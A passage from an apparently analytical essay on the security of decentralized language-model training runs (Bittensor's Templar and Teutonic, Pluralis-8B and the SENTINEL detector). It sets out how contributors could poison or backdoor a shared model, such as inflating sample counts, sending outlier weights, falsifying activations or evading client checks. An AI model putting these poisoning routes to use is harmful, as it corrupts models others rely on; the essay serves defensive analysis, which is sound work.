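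Some facts about who controls Bittensor are independent of both men's accounts. Bittensor is a proof-of-authority blockchain, in which only approved computers may add entries to the ledger. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* states that the Rao Foundation, which develops the core software, runs these computers, and that only a group called the Triumvirate can upgrade the blockchain. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* instead names the Opentensor Foundation as controlling the chain. According to Unchained, a website called Tao Papers claimed that 38 of 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure that Steeves controlled. That claim rests on leaked documents and the site's own analysis of the blockchain.

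So even if Steeves cannot stop a payment himself, a small group can change the software that calculates the payments Gauntlet relies on. The group could not have edited the model directly, because the updates and checkpoints were in cloud storage, not on the blockchain. But it could have changed the rules for who can register or how much influence validators have, and the most influential validator selected the contributors in the 1.2-billion-parameter run. No one has claimed that this happened to Covenant-72B, which was already finished when the dispute became public.

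Bittensor has promised to spread control more widely. Blockworks describes plans to let token holders nominate the computers that run the chain, and a June 2026 roadmap in which Steeves aims for full decentralization by about December 2027. On the night of the exit, he proposed "lock-based subnet ownership", under which a team would keep control of its subnet by locking up tokens for a long period. Investors could then see well in advance if an owner was preparing to sell.

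Covenant AI told its followers that it would continue decentralized training elsewhere and announce new projects soon. No comparable run under its name seems to have followed. OpenAgents claims in *OAPN #3* that some people connected to Templar's distributed training have since moved to its own network.

### What replaced Templar

According to TAO Daily, Steeves rebuilt the subnet within four days under the name Teutonic and wrote that it would train a model with 1 trillion parameters. Teutonic's first published model, described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 8.6 billion parameters and came out of a 70-day contest between June and August 2026.

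Teutonic's peers train separately instead of averaging their updates. Each one downloads the best model so far, called the king, and trains it with any text and method it chooses. An evaluator then tests the king and the challenger on the same passages. The challenger becomes king only if a statistical test shows that it lowers the loss by more than 0.0015. Challengers won 203 of these 2,163 duels. At the default significance level of 0.001, chance alone would account for only about two of those wins.

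Teutonic-I averaged 62.3 across 11 benchmarks, and Covenant-72B averaged 57.6. Nobody has independently reproduced these results, and the model card does not say whether the developers checked the training data for benchmark questions.

The contest protects well against free riding, because a copy of the king cannot beat the king, and it needs no limit on the size of updates. But a winner supplies every weight in the model, while a contributor to Covenant-72B had roughly a sixteenth of the influence on one round. An attacker who lowered the loss by 0.002 and added a backdoor would win the duel, and later challengers would start from the altered model. The best checkpoint was king number 191, so it descends from 190 earlier winners, and the model card describes no test of these winners other than measuring their loss.

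## Pluralis-8B in 2026: open admission with key roles kept by the operator

Covenant-72B was open to anyone who could supply eight data-center GPUs. Two months after Covenant AI described that run, Pluralis Research opened Pluralis-8B, which admitted single consumer graphics cards and excluded most data-center GPUs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the run and the software behind it, also called Agora.

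The model has 8.6 billion parameters. Training lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and covered 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that Templar also used. Outsiders contributed 330 machines over the run, about 60 at any one time. Admission was automated, so nobody needed personal approval, but Pluralis kept several of the most sensitive roles for its own machines.

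### Who ran which part

A consumer card has too little memory to train a model of this size, so Pluralis divided the model into seven consecutive stages, much as IOTA does. The first stage turns tokens into numbers and contains 6 of the model's 32 layers. The next five have 4 layers each, and the last has 6 layers and computes the loss. Each machine holds a copy of one stage.

Programs called trainers, which need no GPU, move the text through the stages. A trainer sends one sequence of 4,096 tokens to a machine in the first stage, receives that machine's output (the activations), forwards it to a machine in the second stage, and continues until the last stage returns the loss. The trainer then passes gradients back through the same machines in reverse order. All data between stages passes through a trainer.

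The machines within a stage train separately, so their copies of its parameters drift apart. Every 20 steps they average 5% of the parameters, a different 5% each time, so they cover all of them every 400 steps. Machines called reducers each collect one slice of these parameters from every machine in the stage, average it and send back the result.

| Role | Pluralis | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
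| First stage | 8 machines | None |
| Each of the five middle stages | 4 machines | About 12 machines |
| Last stage | 16 machines | None |
| Computing the averages | All reducers | None |

Pluralis appears to have run the trainers as well. The company calls the trainers "centralized" in *What is Agora?*, an overview of its runs, and Avraham and colleagues describe stopping hundreds of them to assign new text.

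Pluralis also supplied a large part of the computing power. Its machines in the first and last stages were each rated at about 504 trillion operations per second. If its 20 machines in the middle stages were equally fast, the company provided about 56% of the total computing power midway through the run. An early snapshot of Pluralis's public dashboard shows its share as 92%.

This division of roles prevented some attacks. Contributors to Pluralis-8B could not falsify the average, as any peer in INTELLECT-1's ring could, because they never computed one. They could not misreport the loss either, because only the last stage calculated it. Planting a backdoor should also have been harder, since a contributor received only the layers of its own stage and could not run the whole model to test a trigger phrase.

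In return, contributors had to trust Pluralis almost completely. In this run, Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and stored checkpoints of each stage, so it could have assembled the full model, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights. They acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

### What changed after Node0

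Pluralis kept the averaging for itself mainly to make it more reliable, after trouble in an earlier run called Node0. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that 303 active participants in that run trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens over three weeks in 2025. The machines averaged their gradients at every step, and each machine in a stage averaged one part of them. If one of three machines in a stage failed during averaging, a third of the gradient was not averaged.

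Such failures were frequent. Some machines managed to average with only 10% of their peers, and Node0 removed any machine that failed twice in a row. Pluralis-8B instead averages weights, which change more slowly than gradients, and it can do this in the background while training continues. Only operator machines with fast connections act as reducers.

Node0 had very little protection against workers sending incorrect values. Snewin gives the example of a worker that saves effort by sending random gradients. He says the run used only "a weak form of verification", a code integrity check. He also says Pluralis should eventually add robust optimization and checks on each stage.

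### Getting in

A contributor to Pluralis-8B first had to get past the Authorizer, a central server that admitted machines and assigned each one to a stage. Avraham and colleagues describe four kinds of checks:

- **Hardware:** The machine needed at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Pluralis accepted only consumer and workstation cards and one data-center card, the L40S.
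- **Client build:** The Authorizer checked that the machine was running an unmodified version of Pluralis's software.
- **Reachability:** Other machines had to be able to connect to it.
- **Identity:** The contributor had to log in, so that the operator could later exclude one machine or everything under the same account.

The build check is the only one of the four that concerns false results, and Avraham and colleagues don't explain how it worked. Such checks are usually difficult because the machine's owner controls whatever reports on the software. If the client sends a hash of its own files, for example, a modified client can send the hash of the original. The owner could also pass the check with the original client and then change the program in memory.

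A more reliable method is remote attestation, in which a protected chip signs a statement about the running software. The owner cannot forge the signature without extracting a key from the chip. The published hardware requirements don't mention such a chip, and the description of the Authorizer doesn't suggest that it requested a signed statement. The check could therefore detect an outdated version or a careless modification, but there is no reason to think it could stop a skilled attacker.

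The Authorizer gave each admitted machine a temporary signed credential, much like the one sahajBERT's volunteers used. Machines could verify one another's credentials without contacting the central server for every connection.

Pluralis could remove a machine by refusing to renew its credential. How quickly this worked depended on how long credentials lasted, which Avraham and colleagues don't specify. They also don't say what opening an account required. If an email address was enough, a banned attacker could have returned with a new account.

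The Authorizer's choice of stage gave some protection against a group of attackers. Suppose someone controlled 8 of the 60 contributor places and wanted half of the 16 machines in one stage. If the Authorizer had assigned places at random, the chance of all eight being in the same stage would have been about one in a million. But it sent newcomers to whichever stage was short of machines, so an attacker who joined just after many machines had left one stage could have had a much better chance.

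Pluralis also protected some of its monitoring data. Machines coordinated through a distributed hash table, a directory that they stored jointly and that any admitted machine could write to. The operator's monitor accepted training progress reports only from authorized trainers and verified their signatures, so a contributor could not publish a false loss curve. But a signature shows only who sent a report, and the monitor still relied on each contributor's machine to report its own gradient statistics and GPU use.

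### Rules that ran on the contributor's machine

Two further protections dealt with machines that joined late or had poor connections. Both relied on the contributor's copy of the software to enforce them.

A newcomer started from a checkpoint that Pluralis machines had saved. This was safer than in INTELLECT-1, where newcomers had to trust another peer's copy. But the download took so long that the checkpoint was usually out of date by the time it finished, and averaging old weights with new ones would have set the stage back. The newcomer therefore went through two waiting phases:

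1. For 400 steps, it received the averaged weights but processed no text, and its own weights counted zero in the average. This was long enough to replace every parameter once.
2. For another 100 steps, it processed real text to update its optimizer's running averages, while its weights still counted zero.

This resembles BTARD's probation period, but Pluralis-8B tested only whether newcomers could complete the averaging rounds on time and did not check their gradients. In the second phase, a newcomer was already sending activations and gradients to other stages, so it could disturb other machines' training even though its weight of zero kept its parameters out of the average.

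In the published algorithm, each machine also determines its own phase and sets its own weight to zero. A modified client could therefore have announced that it was up to date and started contributing at once. Pluralis might have detected this on its servers, but Avraham and colleagues don't describe such a check.

The removal rule has a similar weakness. A machine shut itself down if it failed two of its last three averaging rounds, found invalid values in its gradients, or lost its connection. Avraham and colleagues explain that Pluralis had no special access to contributors' computers, so enforcing the rule locally avoided the need for a central supervisor. The rule worked for honest volunteers with slow connections or broken GPUs, but an attacker could have run a client without it.

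The sample count is the most worrying value that a contributor's machine reported about itself. The reducers weighted each machine by the number of text samples it reported processing since the last round. With 2,048 samples per step and 16 machines in a stage, an average machine processes 2,560 samples in 20 steps. If one machine falsely reported 38,400, it would have as much weight as the other 15 combined.

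Trainers sent out all the samples, so they could have exposed this by adding up how many each machine received. Avraham and colleagues don't mention such a check.

### How far one contributor could move the model

Even with a truthful sample count, a contributor could have shifted the average far from its correct value. If a parameter is 0.02 on 15 of the 16 machines in a stage and the last machine sends 16.02, the equally weighted average is (15 × 0.02 + 16.02)/16 = 1.02, or 51 times what it should be. The reducers then send this value to the whole stage. Each round covers only 5% of the parameters, but the attacker could reach all of them over 20 rounds.

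Avraham and colleagues describe no limit on the weights that a machine sends and no check of those weights against the other copies. Each machine clips its own gradients before taking a training step, but an attacker can still change the weights after that step. They also did not look for outliers after the fact. They measured how far the copies in a stage drifted apart, but they saved weights only from Pluralis machines, so their analysis leaves out the contributors' machines, which made up three-quarters of a typical middle stage.

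A contributor could also have sent false activations. In a stage with 16 machines, each processes about 6% of the text on average, and faster machines process more. A machine that returned nonsense for its share would disturb every other stage, as in IOTA. Clipping does help here, because honest machines limit the length of their own gradients and therefore how strongly the false signals can affect a single step, but it does not correct the direction of those gradients.

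### A detector that Pluralis had already tested

*SENTINEL*, a March 2026 paper, shares seven of its eight authors with the report on Pluralis-8B. It describes a method that checks the activations and gradients passed between stages and, unlike IOTA's validators, does not replay a stage's work. The method relies on trusted verifiers, which can run on the trainers because all the data already passes through the trainers.

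For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of what the machines normally send. At each step, it updates the old average m with the mean h of the new activations:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1h

If m is 10 for one number and the new mean is 12, m becomes 10.2. The verifier then measures how far each machine's output is from m in four ways, one of which counts changes of sign. It estimates the normal range of distances during an initial phase with only honest machines. Suppose the middle half of the normal distances lies between 0.8 and 1.0, with a median of 0.9. The usual rule allows 1.5 times the width of this range, or 0.3, on either side of the median, so the verifier flags a distance above 1.2 or below 0.6. It adjusts the factor of 1.5 during training to keep false alarms rare.

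The verifier bans a machine immediately for one extreme deviation or after five smaller ones. A machine can reduce its deviation count by behaving normally for 100 steps, which protects honest machines with temporary problems.

The researchers tested the method on a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 128 workers. A quarter of the machines in each stage were malicious, and a quarter of those attacked at a time. Lower loss is better:

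| Attack | Attackers detected | Loss with detector | Loss without detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Gradients replaced with ones | 100% | 3.816 | 10.630 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 79% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| All gradients reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
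| 1% of gradient signs changed | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

The detector reliably stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model. It even caught attackers who knew how it worked and kept their own running average. But it missed reversed gradients completely, probably because gradients vary around zero, so a reversed gradient is about as far from the average as the original.

Missed attacks raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which makes the model's next-token predictions nearly 20% more uncertain. *SENTINEL* describes this effect as limited, and it is small compared with a loss of 11.761, but an operator would not want to accept it. The test lasted only 5,000 steps, so it doesn't show whether the gap would grow or shrink in a longer run.

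The detector's false alarms varied widely. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model with attackers sending old activations, it removed five honest machines for every three malicious ones. On a 4-billion-parameter model with mixed attacks, about 95% of the machines it flagged were malicious, but it missed nearly a third of the attackers.

Pluralis-8B met several of the method's conditions unusually well. The method assumes that the first and last stages are honest, and Pluralis ran both. It also needs a period with only honest machines, and Pluralis trained the model on its own machines for the first 5,000 steps. Finally, it assumes that fewer than half of the machines in any stage are malicious. That assumption would have failed only if at least 8 of the 12 contributors in a stage were malicious.

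Still, there is no sign that Pluralis turned it on. Avraham and colleagues describe no verification of activations or gradients. The *Overview* page of Pluralis' Agora documentation says that defending against peers who join to disrupt training is "not yet implemented in Agora today". The page is undated, but it describes the same averaging scheme that Pluralis-8B used, in which 5% of the parameters are averaged every 20 steps.

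Scale may have been one obstacle, because the researchers had tested the method with 32 trainers, each keeping its own averages, whereas Pluralis-8B had 745 active trainers. Each step had 2,048 sequences, so each trainer handled fewer than three on average and would have sent one to any given machine in a 16-machine stage only about every six steps. At that rate, a trainer would need about 29 steps, or 24 minutes, to collect five violations from one machine, unless the trainers shared their counts.

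The detector would not have checked the weight averaging either. *SENTINEL* explicitly leaves that to other defenses and shows that its method still works when combined with Krum. But the attackers in that experiment falsified the signals between stages, so it does not show that Krum would have protected the averages in Pluralis-8B.

In September 2026, Pluralis tested a new version of Agora on a 13-billion-parameter model. According to Pluralis, machines in this version send activations directly to one another instead of through central trainers. This removes a bottleneck, but it also changes the part of the system where the verifiers would have been, so a trusted verifier would need another way to see the data.

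### Faults in the live run

Contributors' machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times, counting repeats by the same machine, according to Avraham and colleagues. The run was open for roughly five weeks, so a machine left about every hour and a half. About 61 machines were present at a time, so an average stay lasted around three and a half days.

The most serious disturbance came near step 40,000, when many contributors left at once. The loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps (more than a day at 50 seconds per step) without Pluralis having to intervene. Avraham and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been an owner withdrawing many machines, a cloud provider failing or a network problem. If one owner did control many of the machines, that owner could also have mounted a coordinated attack, although nothing suggests that anyone did.

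Timeouts were frequent in the middle stages. A contributor had to send about 1,450 megabits per averaging round, which takes roughly 7 seconds at the minimum speed of 200 megabits per second. The software allowed 150 seconds, so slow connections alone cannot explain the timeouts. Avraham and colleagues think the more likely causes are broken connections, contributors leaving mid-round, and delays in returning the results.

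The averaging tolerated most of these failures. In the middle stage, which Avraham and colleagues examined closely, the reducers collected 99–100% of the expected data on average, and in the worse rounds they typically missed the data from one of the 16 machines. Returning the averages was less reliable. Some machines received only three of the four slices and kept their old values for the fourth. When failures increased around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, the copies drifted further apart, but the next successful rounds brought them back together.

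In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, convergence suffered only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85%, and it recovered fully after the failing machines were gone. A stage of 16 machines stays above that level after losing two (87.5%) but not three (81%). This result supports the rule of removing machines after two failures in three rounds, but it applies only to missing data, because a machine that sends false weights on time counts as a full participant.

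Some faults were in the operator's own systems. Two requests arriving at almost the same moment could both get the last free place, so the number of contributors sometimes exceeded the limit of 60, reaching 63. The monitor that tracked who was in the network was offline from 18 May until the run opened to contributors. Neither seems to have done any harm.

### Signs of attacks

Avraham and colleagues report no attack and do not say that anyone looked for one. The closest thing to evidence is the list of rejected requests to join. The Authorizer received more than 3.3 million requests and rejected 99.98% of them. Of these rejections, 89% were because the run was full and 10.5% because the request was malformed. The remaining rejections, under 0.5%, include outdated or modified clients, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens.

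Even if half of that last group came from modified clients, that would not show that anyone tried to sabotage the model. A volunteer might have changed the code to fix a bug or support a new graphics card, and a single machine often sent thousands of requests. However, the figures exclude any modified client that passed the check.

The loss curve is some evidence against general damage to the model. Pluralis trained a reference model on a conventional cluster with the same compression and text, and its loss was only slightly lower than that of Pluralis-8B. This is a better comparison than any available for INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B, because the reference run used the same method as Pluralis-8B. But the reference run stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and outside contributors were absent for the first 5,000, so the comparison covers only 22,000 of the 55,000 steps in which they took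 part. As with the other runs, it also provides little evidence about backdoors.

### What open participation cost

The limit of 60 contributors kept most applicants out. Requests came from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of them never got a machine into the run. Those that succeeded waited a median of 5.8 hours, and the longest wait was 11 days. Pluralis set the limit because each newcomer forces the shared directory to reorganize, and because copies of a stage drift apart more easily when there are more of them. The limit also restricted how many places an attacker could occupy.

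The 500 steps of synchronization then took about 7 more hours at 50 seconds per step. The new machine did no training for the first 400 steps, or about 5.6 hours. If all 669 joins had included this wait, it would have taken about 7% of the total time that contributors' machines spent in the run.

Opening the run also slowed its coordination. After contributors joined, reading from and writing to the shared directory took 9 to 10 times as long on Pluralis's machines, and averaging in the middle stages took up to 8 times as long. This was because contributors had slower connections and directory requests now had to pass through their machines, not because anyone's work was being checked. Averaging ran in the background, so the longer rounds did not normally interrupt training.

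Pluralis reports an overall efficiency of 63%. For each trillion operations per second of rated GPU speed, the run processed 4.2 tokens per second, while a conventional run on eight H100s processed 6.74. The difference is listed on the dashboard as "protocol overhead", but security checks don't explain it, because most of the admission checks happened once per machine and verifying a signature takes a tiny fraction of a second.

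Other causes explain the gap much better. GPUs in the middle stages were busy less than half of the time on average, partly because they waited for data and partly because Pluralis had provided more machines than it needed so that the run would not slow down when some left. Machines also repeated the forward pass before computing gradients instead of keeping the intermediate results in memory, which adds roughly a third to the computation. The conventional run also used a different model and faster connections. To measure the effect of the protections, Pluralis would have had to run the same machines with and without them.

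The waiting period for newcomers is the only protective measure that probably had a visible effect on this figure. If contributors supplied about 44% of the computing power and lost 7% of their time to waiting, the total fell by around 3%.

A basic check on the weights, such as taking the coordinate-wise median instead of the mean, would have needed fewer resources. In each averaging round, a reducer received about 11 million parameters from each of 16 machines. To find the medians, it would have had to sort 16 numbers 11 million times every 1,000 seconds, which an ordinary server can easily do. It could have processed the data in the existing 2-megabyte pieces, keeping only 32 megabytes in memory for each set of 16. The median might have slowed learning, since honest copies also differ, and Pluralis would have had to test that. But it would have rejected the value of 16.02 in the earlier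 example without trusting the sender's software or its sample count.
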